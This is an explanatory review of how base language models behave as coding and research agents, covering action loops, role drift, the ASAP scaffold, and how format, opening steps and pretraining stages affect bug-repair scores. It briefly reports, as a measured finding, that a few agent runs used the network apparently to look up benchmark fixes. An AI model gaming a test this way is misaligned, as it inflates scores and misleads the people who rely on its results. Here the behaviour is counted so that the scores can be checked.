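Temperature, penalties and cache deletion all act on tokens, but whether a repeated command is a mistake depends on what has happened since it was last run. Rerunning the tests is good practice after editing a file, but usually not when nothing has changed. Only the scaffold has a reliable record of both the commands and their effects, so it is the best place to catch repeated actions.

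*Focused ReAct* (Li, 2024) restates the original question during the run and stops early if the agent repeats an action. Qin and colleagues instead give the model one more chance. Stopping early saves computing but may leave the task unsolved. A hint lets the model continue, but a base model may copy the hint instead of acting on it, as often happened with Yu and colleagues' steer.

A scaffold could also leave duplicate steps out of the next prompt, so that the failed command and its error appear only once. This would remove the repetition without affecting names, tags or code elsewhere. But it wouldn't give the model an alternative to try, and if the model's uncertainty caused the loop, the model might well generate the same command again.

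### Do post-trained models loop too?

Reasoning models also repeat themselves. Pipis and colleagues tested some on problems from a high-school mathematics competition, and counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. The table gives results for greedy decoding.

| Reasoning model | Responses that looped |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 76% |
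| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 37% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5 billion parameters | 30% |
| QwQ, 32 billion parameters | 4% |

OpenThinker3 learned from QwQ's written solutions, so if it had learned them perfectly, it should loop about as rarely as QwQ. It loops much more often, which is good evidence that imperfect learning causes loops. It also looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest. In one case, the researchers had QwQ continue OpenThinker3's text from a point just before a loop began. QwQ solved much more of the problem and did not loop, so the text alone hadn't made the loop inevitable.

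Some ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families barely looped. Post-training can therefore reduce repetition or bring it back, depending on what it teaches. Pipis and colleagues suggest that reasoning models loop more because their training text often restates facts, backtracks and starts again. Changing that text may help. In another graph experiment, they made the training walks slightly favor untried branches. Under greedy decoding, the trained model never revisited a branch, and its accuracy rose from 44% to 100%.

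Post-trained agents also repeat actions. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found that agents built on models such as o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.5 repeatedly made the same tool calls. The vast majority of these repeats were retries of failed calls, and the study found no evidence that agents were usefully revisiting old data with a new hypothesis. Base models may still be more prone to repetition, but nobody has yet tested this by running a base model and its post-trained version in the same scaffold with the same loop detector.

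## Does it keep the same role over a long run?

A base model can stop in the right places and use the right labels but no longer write as the agent. In the invented run, line 8 was labeled as a thought but read as if a project maintainer had written it. Role drift is a gradual change in who seems to be writing under the same label. An abrupt switch, such as writing the user's next message, usually comes with a new label that a stop sequence can catch, but drift produces no string for the scaffold to match.

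An agent's tone can change without its role drifting. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and allows that the same persona may write formally at work and casually with friends. An agent whose thoughts get shorter during a tedious search is still in its role. The role has changed if the agent starts writing as a maintainer who asks the reader which version they are running. It may then also stop issuing commands, since a maintainer waiting for a reply has nothing to run.

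### An author inferred from the text

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a language model predicts text partly by inferring what kind of author would have written it. He illustrates this with an artificial encyclopedia. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article contains ten statements by one author, whose type is not given.

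Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 of these articles. Of the articles it then generated, 31% fitted a type A author, 33% a type B author, and 36% only a type O author, close to the equal shares in the training data. A simple classifier identified the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for type A articles, 89% of the generated statements were type A.

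The model starts writing without a fixed author to imitate. Its first few statements are partly random, and later ones follow from whichever author those suggest. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* compares this to a game of 20 questions in which the model is supposed to have picked an object. If the player regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies. Similarly, a prompt that describes a helpful assistant only narrows the possible characters, and the rest of the conversation can extend or overwrite that description.

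One slip can therefore have lasting effects. In the artificial encyclopedia, if a text makes a statement that only type A authors would reject, then one that only type B authors would reject, its author must be type O. A good predictor would then keep producing contradictions, because type O authors contradict themselves.

Real models infer authors less reliably. Andreas describes a test of common misconceptions in which a model answered truthfully about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt. Attributing the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. The opening influenced which author the model imitated, but 42% of the answers attributed to the professor were still wrong.

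### When the run outweighs the opening

A simple calculation shows what this account predicts for an agent. Suppose the writer is either a skilled engineer or a beginner. After n steps, the odds in favor of the engineer are

odds after n steps = odds from the opening × Πₜ p(xₜ | engineer) / p(xₜ | beginner)

where xₜ is the text of step t, and each step counts as separate evidence. The opening contributes once, but every new step adds another factor.

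Suppose the opening favors the engineer by 100 to 1, engineers make a mistake in 10% of steps, and beginners in 20%. Each mistake then halves those odds, and each correct step multiplies them by 1.125. The table shows how long this initial advantage lasts on average, depending on how often the model makes mistakes.

| Model's error rate | Steps until the odds are even |
|---|---|
| 10% | Never, because the odds move toward the engineer |
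| 20% | 104 |
| 30% | 37 |
| 40% | 22 |

The numbers are invented, but they show that a long run can strengthen a role as well as weaken it. With these numbers, the model stays in its role if it makes mistakes in fewer than about 15% of steps. Above that rate, it increasingly writes as a beginner, which could lead to more mistakes, as in the self-conditioning Sinha and colleagues describe.

Tool output should affect the role less, because its label attributes it to the tool, but it is still evidence about what kind of document the model is continuing. After several pages of an issue tracker, the model is more likely to write a maintainer's reply, even under a heading meant for the agent's thoughts.

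### What is known about base models

Few researchers have directly studied whether base models keep the same role over a long run. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. In that study, three base models with 24 to 70 billion parameters answered a fixed series of open-ended interview questions, and each prompt included the interview so far. The aim was to create fictional people who could take part in opinion surveys. The interviews averaged 2,500 tokens, and many reached 5,000.

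The models sometimes contradicted the person they had described. For example, a speaker born and raised in California might later claim to have always lived in another state. The models also asked the next interview question themselves, added comments from other speakers, or switched to web page code. Only the contradictions resemble drift, since the others are abrupt changes of speaker or document. Kang and colleagues filtered out such answers but do not report how common they were.

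They also found that longer and more consistent interviews made the models better at answering surveys as members of the group they were supposed to represent. Length evidently doesn't destroy a role if the added text fits it. Their method removed text that didn't fit the role before it could influence later answers.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) had three post-trained models play 275 characters and averaged each model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) for each character. These averages varied most along a range from fantastical figures, such as ghosts and bards, to roles such as consultant and reviewer. The default assistant was close to the consultant end. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average character's activations to the default assistant's.

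Lu and colleagues ran text written by the post-trained Gemma 2 27B through its base version and found nearly the same main directions in the activations of both. They also shifted the activations of two base models toward the assistant end while the models completed phrases such as "My job is to". With this shift, the completions described helpful professionals, such as therapists, more often and a spiritual purpose less often. So base models already distinguish between kinds of character, as the inferred-author account requires. These tests don't show whether a base model stays with one character, because Lu and colleagues measured drift only in post-trained models.

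Evidence from agent loops is mostly indirect. While developing their scaffold, Qin and colleagues noted two recurring failures in base models, early submission and repeated actions, but not role drift. Drift may be a smaller problem in practice, but they weren't testing for it, and a thought written by the wrong character could go unnoticed if a valid command followed it.

### Drift in post-trained models

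In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own instruction, such as always replying in French or always being joyful. To check whether a copy still followed its instruction, the researchers went back to each round, replaced its partner's message with a test question, and scored the new answer with a short program. Across 200 conversations, the copies gradually stopped following their own instructions and began to follow their partner's.

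They suspected that the models were paying less attention to the instruction. For each new token, an attention head divides its attention among all earlier tokens, in shares αₜ,ᵢ that add up to one. The total share for an instruction of length s is

π(t) = αₜ,₁ + … + αₜ,ₛ

If a head attended to every token equally, the opening's share of its attention would fall steadily as the text grew. In an agent run with a 500-token opening and 30,000 tokens of later steps, the share would be down to 1.6%. But in the head that Li and colleagues plotted from LLaMA2-7B, the share stayed almost constant while the model was writing and dropped sharply between its turns. They call this attention decay and suggest that text from the other speaker causes the drops. They note that the problem doesn't arise when a model is only continuing a text, because nobody else adds to it. In an agent loop, the scaffold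 adds an observation after every command, so a base model might be affected too. The evidence shows only that attention and obedience decline together, and doesn't establish that one causes the other.

An agent can drift so far that it takes on the other agent's role. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) paired customer agents with seller agents in more than 2,500 conversations, mostly about hotel bookings, car sales and industrial supplies. In one, after the hotel agent confirmed a reservation, the customer agent confirmed it again and said it looked forward to welcoming the guest. Such failures occurred in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the domain, and first appeared at turn 7.6 on average. The study examined only the 93% of conversations that ended successfully, so a measure of task completion would have missed all of these failures.

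These rates may not carry over to base models. Customer agents lost their role more often than sellers did, and Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest this is because post-training mostly teaches models to serve customers. A base model has had no such training, so it might drift from seller to customer as often as from customer to seller, or it might be less stable in both roles.

Lu and colleagues studied three models in conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. The models stayed close to the default assistant when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when discussing emotional problems or their own nature. The coding results are reassuring for software agents, though these models had been trained to be assistants, and the conversations were much shorter than many agent runs.

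In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested models on much longer records of coding agents at work. At several points in a session, they copied it, asked an unrelated question in the copy, such as which programming language the model liked best, and then discarded the copy. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual assistant style, which disclaims personal preferences. In a session of 9,643 agent steps, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than they did after meaningless filler text of the same length. The shift often appeared by the first measurement instead of building up over the run.

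The size of the drop is uncertain. Over 57 sessions, one recent model's score fell by an average of only 0.165 points, and judges from five model families disagreed on whether scores had gone down or up. In a later extension, Claude Opus 5's score fell by 1.20 points, while GPT-6's barely changed. Naming a favorite language is also a mild lapse, and the models still identified themselves as AI. The measure means little for base models, since they never acquired the assistant style.

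### Is the opening just too far away?

In *ContextEcho*, filler text had less effect than a real session, even though it put the same distance between the opening and the question. This is evidence against drift being simply a failure to use instructions that are many pages back. But meaningless filler is easy to ignore, so real text may still make an instruction harder to find. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects changed the models' style about as much as the original session did. This fits the inferred-author account, since a transcript full of debugging suggests a programmer, and programmers tend to have favorite languages.

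Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the Assistant Axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. The model's position on the axis therefore depended more on what it had just read than on its previous position. If the same is true in an agent loop, a single strange observation could affect the model's role more than the number of steps does.

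The experiment by Li and colleagues is harder to interpret. A chatbot that had only lost track of an instruction to write in French should return to its default behavior, not adopt its partner's instruction. But it could also adopt its partner's instruction if its attention moved from its own instruction to the recent messages, where the partner's style was easy to copy. Distance from the instruction and imitation of the partner would then both contribute.

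The available data for base models don't separate the two explanations. The Tencent group's own model repaired 10.15% of bugs at the end of its second pretraining stage and 27.30% at the end of the third. The third stage was the first to include agent trajectories, but it also increased the training context from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Later increases to 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, with further trajectory training, raised the score to only 30.65%, so context length probably wasn't the main limit by then. However, these scores measure bug repair and don't show whether the model kept its role.

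A more direct test would copy a base model's run at several points, as Ding and colleagues did, and continue each copy in two ways. In one, the model would complete a sentence about the role the opening assigned, and in the other, it would take the next step. If the model names the role correctly but writes as someone else, it has drifted. If it can't name the role, it has probably lost access to the opening.

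### Can a scaffold prevent drift?

Repeating the instructions helps chat models follow them. Li and colleagues inserted the original instruction again before some of the user's messages, which worked especially well late in a conversation but used up context. They compared it with split-softmax, a method that raises the instruction's share of attention from π to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. Split-softmax worked better early in the conversation and used no extra context, but it requires access to the model's internals. Stronger versions of both methods lowered scores on a general knowledge test.

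A base model may copy a repeated instruction instead of following it, as happened with the one Yu and colleagues used. Even post-trained models can do this. Shekkizhar and colleagues added a reminder of the agent's identity to its earlier messages every few turns. One customer agent had already started writing as the hotel. It kept doing so, then added a copy of the reminder that it was a customer.

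Requiring the agents to fill in a field with their role before writing each message worked better, and the failure rate fell to 9%. This test left out the Gemini models, which included the one with the highest failure rate, so part of the improvement may come from the choice of models. With a base model, the scaffold can write the role itself, for example by starting each step with "Engineer's reasoning:" instead of a general heading. Because the model tends to continue patterns, this heading would help it keep the role. None of these studies tested this on a base model, and it might help less once the text under that heading already sounds like someone else.

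Shortening the context has mixed support. Many coding agents use compaction, which replaces the older part of a session with a summary. Across 169 compactions, Ding and colleagues found an average change in drift of −0.03 points, perhaps because a summary of a coding session still reads like a coding session. Deleting old steps removes more of the evidence than summarizing them does. In the calculation above, a model with a 30% error rate loses the opening's advantage in 37 steps. If the scaffold keeps the opening and only the latest 12 steps, the odds would on average still favor the engineer by about 22 to 1, but the agent would lose what it had learned from the deleted observations.

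Kang and colleagues instead kept bad text out of the record. A post-trained model checked each interview answer for contradictions, changes of speaker and stray code, and the base model tried again if the answer failed. An agent's scaffold could check each thought the same way before running the command. This would keep a slip from influencing later steps, but each attempt would require an extra model call. In a test of the base model's abilities, the checker would have to ignore whether the command was a good idea, or the score would partly reflect the checker's skill.

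## How much does a scaffold built for text continuation repair?

Closing tags, prefills and checks for repeated actions each prevent one kind of failure. To finish a real task, a base model needs them all to work together for dozens of steps, and researchers who test base models doubted this was possible.

### The case against full agent runs

In their October 2025 paper *APTBench*, Qin and colleagues wrote that it was "not feasible" to test base models end to end on real multi-turn agent tasks. They argued that base models struggle with complex instructions and that existing agent benchmarks were designed for post-trained models. They instead cut successful trajectories into 5,982 questions about software work and web research. Some questions show the model the first steps of a task and ask for the next command, while others ask it to choose between several plans or code changes.

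Yu and colleagues audited 1,682 of the software questions and judged 43.2% invalid, because the official answer was wrong or another option was just as good. In one, two options had identical text but only one counted as correct. Even so, ten base models' average scores on the questions ranked them in nearly the same order as their post-trained versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified, with rank correlations of 0.88 for the software questions and 0.90 for the research questions. A developer could therefore use these scores to choose a checkpoint, but they don't show how the model would behave over a whole run.

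A score of zero can also be misleading. GLM-4.5, a base model with 355 billion parameters, scored 0% when it had to write the next command of a bug repair and only an exact match counted, while the smaller GLM-4.5-Air scored 27%. Yet GLM-4.5 can evidently write usable commands, because it later repaired 16% of real bugs in one scaffold and 20% in another.

Full runs at first seemed to confirm the doubts. When Yu and colleagues ran six base models from a cold start, only Qwen3.5-35B-A3B repaired any bugs (20.2%). They concluded that such runs can't rank base models. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) also call agent benchmarks unreliable before post-training. They gave every checkpoint the same round of agent training before testing it, and even their short version used 33 billion tokens.

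PaLM's earlier success with ReAct left this question open because those tasks used only a few kinds of command and didn't involve working in a real code repository.

### The ASAP scaffold

A year after *APTBench*, Qin and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, ran full agent tasks with six base models. Their method, Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation (ASAP), treats a base model as a model that continues text rather than as an incomplete chat model. It keeps the weights fixed and uses a prompt with no chat markers or system message.

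ASAP is a set of small changes to four existing scaffolds. SWE-agent and OpenHands let a model repair software, Terminus-2 gives it a command line, and the fourth lets it search for answers to research questions. ASAP mainly changes the text that the model reads and writes, and leaves the tasks and most of each scaffold's logic alone.

Each step puts the thought under a heading in Markdown, a notation programmers often use for documentation. The command and its result go inside XML tags, which are labels in angle brackets. Qin and colleagues chose this format because it resembles the shell logs and structured text in pretraining data. The table shows one step, with invented content for the `mean()` bug. Bash is a common command-line language.

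| Text | Who writes it |
|---|---|
| `## Thinking` | Scaffold |
| The crash happens on an empty list. I should read the function first. | Model |
| `<bash>` | Model |
| `cat stats.py` | Model |
| `</bash>` | Model; the scaffold then halts generation |
| `<observation>` | Scaffold |
| `def mean(xs): return sum(xs) / len(xs)` | Scaffold, from the real file |
| `</observation>` | Scaffold |
| `## Thinking` | Scaffold, to begin the next step |

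The prompt includes a reference prefix, the first three steps of another model's trajectory on the same task, so the base model doesn't have to start the run itself. Qin and colleagues collected trajectories from three post-trained models, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M2.7. For each task, they picked one at random, and all six base models continued from the same prefix. The three steps might list the repository's files or open some that look relevant, but the researchers checked that they did not reveal the fix. They stopped at three steps because some longer prefixes contained parts of the correct code change.

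From the fourth step on, the base model gets no help except the single hints against premature submission and repeated actions. The scaffold never writes a command or an edit for the model.

### Scores for six base models

Qin and colleagues ran every model eight times on each task. Besides SWE-bench Verified, they used Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks, and BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions that require searching. The table gives Pass@1, the average percentage of tasks solved in a single attempt.

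| Base model | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent | SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.70 | 37.52 | 25.84 | 29.44 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.23 | 39.23 | 26.69 | 26.31 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85 | 32.95 | 19.80 | 20.53 |
| GLM-4.5 | 15.97 | 19.73 | 16.01 | 23.34 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.38 | 4.00 | 13.76 | 17.36 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 7.12 | 4.67 | 12.50 | 14.64 |

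Every model scored above zero on every test, so full agent runs with base models are feasible. The scores also differ clearly between models. In SWE-agent, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B repaired more than four times as many bugs as Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model of similar size from the previous generation.

The scores still depend on the scaffold that ASAP modifies. On the same bugs, Qwen3.5-9B scored 11 points higher with OpenHands than with SWE-agent, while Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 3 points lower. The two scaffolds rank the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but the gap between two models can change a good deal.

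A model could also score well by looking up the fix online. Qin and colleagues searched the commands from 24,000 software runs and found that 0.6% tried to use the network. The model appeared to be looking for the solution in only 17 runs. Even if all 17 succeeded for that reason, discounting them would lower no model's score by more than 0.23 points. This check can't detect a fix that the model had already read in pretraining, which may well happen with bugs from public projects.

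### Occasional and reliable success

Repeated attempts show how stable these abilities are. If a model solves a task in c of n runs, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. A bug that the model repairs in two of eight runs has a Pass@1 of 25% and a Pass@4 of about 79%. With eight runs, Pass@8 is simply the share of bugs repaired at least once. These are the results in SWE-agent:

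| Base model | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Bugs repaired in all eight runs, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.70 | 59.40 | 82 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.23 | 56.20 | 67 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85 | 46.60 | 16 |
| GLM-4.5 | 15.97 | 41.40 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.38 | 24.20 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 7.12 | 23.00 | 0 |

In eight attempts at each of 500 bugs, Qwen3-30B-A3B repaired 121 (24.2%) at least once but none every time. It succeeded in 7.38% of attempts, a rate that would have repaired about 46% of the bugs at least once if all had been equally hard for it. Its successes were therefore concentrated in a smaller group of bugs, and even there it was unreliable. This makes a single run poor evidence of whether a weak base model can repair a given bug. But a developer who doesn't already have a test for the bug can't tell which of eight attempts worked, so Pass@8, the share of bugs repaired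 at least once in eight attempts, overstates how useful the model would be in practice.

### How close does it come to training?

We can judge how much the scaffold achieves by comparing it with light training. Qin and colleagues trained four of the base models on the same 70,000 examples and then tested them in SWE-agent. The table gives Pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Base model with ASAP | After light training |
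|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.23 | 37.47 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85 | 24.60 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.38 | 19.60 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 7.12 | 18.70 |

With the scaffold, the two Qwen3.5 models scored within about 3 points of their trained versions. The other two reached less than 40% of their trained scores, because training more than doubled their results. A scaffold apparently helps most when the model has already learned roughly how an agent works.

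The light training was not meant to maximize scores. Under ASAP, the larger Qwen3.5 base model reached about 70% of the score of its developers' own post-trained version, and the MiMo base model reached about half.

### Changing only the format

To find out which parts of ASAP matter, Qin and colleagues changed the format and kept the rest of the setup the same. They ran SWE-agent three times on each of 100 randomly chosen bugs from SWE-bench Verified. Pass@3 is the percentage of bugs repaired in at least one of the three runs.

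| Format | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Pass@1 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Pass@3 | MiMo-V2.5, Pass@1 | MiMo-V2.5, Pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 4.33 | 13.00 | 14.67 | 30.00 |
| Markdown | 21.67 | 35.00 | 30.67 | 47.00 |
| XML | 27.00 | 38.00 | 38.00 | 52.00 |
| Markdown and XML | 33.00 | 50.00 | 42.00 | 59.00 |

With the same weights and the same bugs, the Qwen model made 13 successful repairs in 300 runs with JSON and 99 with the mixed format. Many ordinary agents exchange tool calls in JSON, so a developer who put this model into one of them might conclude that it can hardly program.

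Qin and colleagues suggest that base models have trouble maintaining a rigid structure. JSON is particularly awkward for code because a command inside a JSON string needs a backslash before every quotation mark, and each line break becomes `\n`. An edit to a Python function turns into one long line that looks unlike most code in pretraining, and one missing quotation mark can prevent the scaffold from parsing the whole action. Between XML tags, the model can write the same edit as it would appear in a file.

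MiMo's lead over Qwen also depended on the format. With JSON, MiMo made more than three times as many successful repairs, but with Markdown and XML its lead shrank to about a quarter. Part of its advantage with JSON evidently came from handling that format better.

Adding Markdown to XML gave MiMo 12 more successful runs out of 300, which could be chance. The Qwen model gained 18, and both models improved on both measures, so the mixed format is probably somewhat better. The gap between JSON and the other formats is much larger and hard to explain by chance.

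### Changing only the opening steps

Qin and colleagues also varied the length of the reference prefix on 100 bugs, again with three runs each.

| Steps in the prefix | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Pass@1 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Pass@3 | MiMo-V2.5, Pass@1 | MiMo-V2.5, Pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.00 | 41.00 | 28.00 | 46.00 |
| 1 | 27.67 | 43.00 | 32.00 | 53.00 |
| 3 | 33.00 | 50.00 | 42.00 | 59.00 |

In the first row, which is effectively a cold start in a suitable format, both models repaired about a quarter of the bugs. Yu and colleagues' claim that base models typically have zero chance of success in full agent runs, even with many attempts, holds for five models in their own test but not for base models in general.

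The prefix could help by demonstrating the format and by giving the model a start on the task. For example, if the third step opens the file that contains the bug, the base model no longer has to find that file, though it still has to work out the repair. Three competent steps may also lead the model to continue as a competent author would, if it infers the author from the text as Andreas describes.

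Compared with no prefix, a three-step prefix from the stronger model raised Qwen's score by 9 points and MiMo's by 14. The stronger model's guidance can account for at most that much of each score, so most of each model's successes don't depend on it.

Qin and colleagues tested whether the choice of prefix mattered by having another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, write new ones. No score changed by more than 3 points, and MiMo remained ahead, so the results probably don't depend on a few lucky prefixes. But GLM-5.3-Flash's prefixes could have led the base models toward the same relevant files, so the test doesn't show whether prefixes help by guiding the models to those files or by demonstrating the format. A prefix from a different bug could separate the two, because it would show the format without giving any clue about the task.

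### One model in both sets of runs

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is the only base model that both groups tested in full runs on SWE-bench Verified, so it offers the most direct comparison.

| Setup | Bugs in the test | Bugs repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues' cold start | 500 | 20.2 |
| ASAP in SWE-agent, JSON, three-step prefix | 100 | 4.3 |
| ASAP in SWE-agent, Markdown and XML, no prefix | 100 | 24.0 |
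| ASAP in SWE-agent, Markdown and XML, three-step prefix | 100 | 33.0 |
| ASAP in SWE-agent, Markdown and XML, three-step prefix | 500 | 34.2 |
| ASAP in OpenHands, Markdown and XML, three-step prefix | 500 | 39.2 |

For this model, the prefix may account for most of ASAP's improvement over the cold start. ASAP added 14 points in SWE-agent and 19 in OpenHands, but without the prefix it scored only about 4 points above the cold start, a difference small enough that it could come from the choice of 100 bugs. On the same 100 bugs, removing the prefix lowered the score by 9 points.

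The format still matters. With JSON, even a three-step prefix left the model far below its cold-start score. The agent that Yu and colleagues used on SWE-bench Verified reads its commands from a fenced block of text, which is also easy for a base model to continue, so their cold start probably already avoided the worst format problems, at least for Qwen.

The scaffolds also differ in other ways that could have large effects on the score. Yu and colleagues list a score of 69.2% for the post-trained version of this model, but it scored 49.4% in the SWE-agent setup of Qin and colleagues. If two setups can put the post-trained model's scores 20 points apart, a gap of 14 to 19 points between two tests of its base model is weak evidence for the effect of ASAP's changes.

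Differences in how the studies treat unfinished work could be enough to explain the gap. The Qwen base model submitted its work in only about a fifth of ASAP runs, so it would score near 20% in a setup that ignored unsubmitted repairs, even if it repaired just as many bugs. The match with the cold-start score may be a coincidence, but it shows why comparing the studies is less reliable than the tests in which Qin and colleagues changed one thing at a time.

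### The models that scored zero

Qin and colleagues also did not test ASAP on the two DeepSeek and three Nemotron base models that had scored zero from a cold start. These models had the most to gain, but nobody knows whether ASAP would help them.

Those zeros are very unlikely to be due to chance. A model with a 1% chance of repairing each of 500 bugs would fail on all of them less than 1% of the time. Even the weakest model under ASAP repaired about 4% of bugs with the worse of its two scaffolds.

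Yu and colleagues' suspicion that Qwen was already familiar with text in an agent format has some support. Qwen describes Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its model page as only pretrained, but adds that it trained the tokens that mark chat messages to make later fine-tuning easier. The model had therefore learned something about conversations divided into turns. The page covers only this smaller model, but the 35-billion-parameter version may well have had similar training. By contrast, Singhal and colleagues report that the Nemotron pretraining data contains almost no agent interactions.

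DeepSeek fits this explanation less well. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical report, the company added agent data late in pretraining to improve the models' coding. Both DeepSeek base models still scored zero, so training on agent records is evidently not enough. The kind of record may matter, since Singhal and colleagues note that training on records from one scaffold transfers poorly to others. If DeepSeek's data used a very different format, the plain-text prompt might have been unfamiliar to the models despite that training.

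A better scaffold would probably help these five models. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues had them continue from just before the decisive edit, with eight attempts per task. The models finished between 18% and 68% of 98 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, so they can issue a working command and write a correct edit. But this test is much easier than ASAP, because its prompts contained the whole investigation, while ASAP provides only three opening steps.

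A good next experiment would be to run DeepSeek-V4-Flash under ASAP, once with no prefix and once with a three-step prefix. A clear success without a prefix would suggest that the cold-start setup caused the zero score. If the model succeeded only with the three-step prefix, it would probably need either an example of the format or help getting started, and testing it with a prefix from an unrelated bug could show which. A score near zero in both cases would be harder to interpret, because the format, rather than the bugs, might still be causing the failures.

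## What still goes wrong when the format is right?

A base model can write every command correctly and still fail to repair a bug. It may read files until it runs out of steps, edit the wrong function, or run a test and ignore the result. The final score doesn't distinguish these failures from those caused by malformed commands, so Qin and colleagues also examined what their models did during each run.

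### One model at nine points in pretraining

The Tencent group first followed its own 30-billion-parameter model through five stages of pretraining. Stage 1 used general text. Stage 2 used higher-quality text, including question-and-answer and instruction data, and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Stages 3 to 5 added agent trajectories. The group tested nine checkpoints, one from the end of each stage and one from two-thirds of the way through each of the first four. Each checkpoint attempted the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified eight times, using the ASAP scaffold and continuing from the same opening steps.

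Between the end of stage 1 and the end of stage 2, the share of turns the parser could read rose from 88.81% to 99.41%, and the share of valid tool calls rose from 79.78% to 97.06%. In a run of 30 calls, that is a drop from about six invalid calls to fewer than one, so malformed commands can't explain most of the failures that remained. At the end of stage 2, only 36.33% of runs produced a patch (a set of code changes) that the grader could apply to the repository, and only 10.15% fixed the bug. The model opened relevant files more often than before, but its editing and testing improved slowly.

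During stage 3, the model's calls stayed reliable and its behavior in the repository changed. By the end, it edited source code in 42.86% of runs and ran tests in 65.64%. Command loops and abnormal endings became much less common.

| | End of stage 2 | End of stage 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that produced an applicable patch | 36.33% | 63.88% |
| Runs that repaired the bug | 10.15% | 27.30% |
| Applicable patches that repaired the bug | 28% | 43% |

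The last row follows from the other two. The stage 3 model produced more patches, and a larger share of them worked. If its patches had worked only as often as the stage 2 model's, it would have repaired about 18% of the bugs. More of the model's runs produced a patch than included an edit to source code, so some patches probably contained only new files, such as a script that reproduces the bug.

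Over the last third of stage 3, the model's repair rate rose by 4.35 points, while its average on ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code rose by only 0.09. Over the last third of stage 2, the repair rate had risen by only 0.73 points and the ordinary test average by 2.31.

### Trajectories or longer text?

Stage 3 also raised the training context from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, and either change could explain the improvement. Trajectories show an author reading a file, editing it and testing the result, so a model trained on them is more likely to do the same during a run. A model trained on longer texts learns to use information from many pages back, which an agent also needs. A run can soon exceed 8,000 tokens, and the scaffold allowed up to 64,000 for the opening steps alone. Qin and colleagues tested the stage 2 model on such long runs using YaRN, a method for stretching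 a model's context beyond its training length. A model that makes poor use of the stretched context might keep exploring because it has lost track of what it found.

Every stage 3 checkpoint had been through both changes, so comparing checkpoints can't separate their effects. Separating them would require training two copies of the stage 2 model on 32,000-token texts, one with trajectories and one with other long documents.

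Singhal and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a Nemotron model that NVIDIA had pretrained with a context of 8,000 tokens. They trained two copies on 100 billion more tokens of mostly software data, with a context of 256,000 tokens. Only one copy's data included agent trajectories. They then gave both copies and the original the same agent fine-tuning and tested all three on SWE-bench Verified in six scaffolds, including OpenAI's Codex. The table gives the percentage of bugs repaired.

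| Scaffold | Original model | Long texts without trajectories | Long texts with trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 59.7 | 60.5 | 63.5 |
| Codex | 42.1 | 45.9 | 61.1 |
| Average of all six | 48.1 | 49.9 | 59.8 |

Long texts without trajectories added less than 2 points on average, and trajectories added about 10 more, so trajectories are more likely the cause of the jump at stage 3. However, all three versions may have learned to use long texts during fine-tuning, which would hide some of the benefit of learning it earlier. Each version also comes from a single training run.

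Training on trajectories helped most in Codex, where the original model was weakest, and least in OpenHands, where it was strongest. The trajectories came from more than ten scaffolds, so the model may have learned to handle unfamiliar formats as well as to repair bugs.

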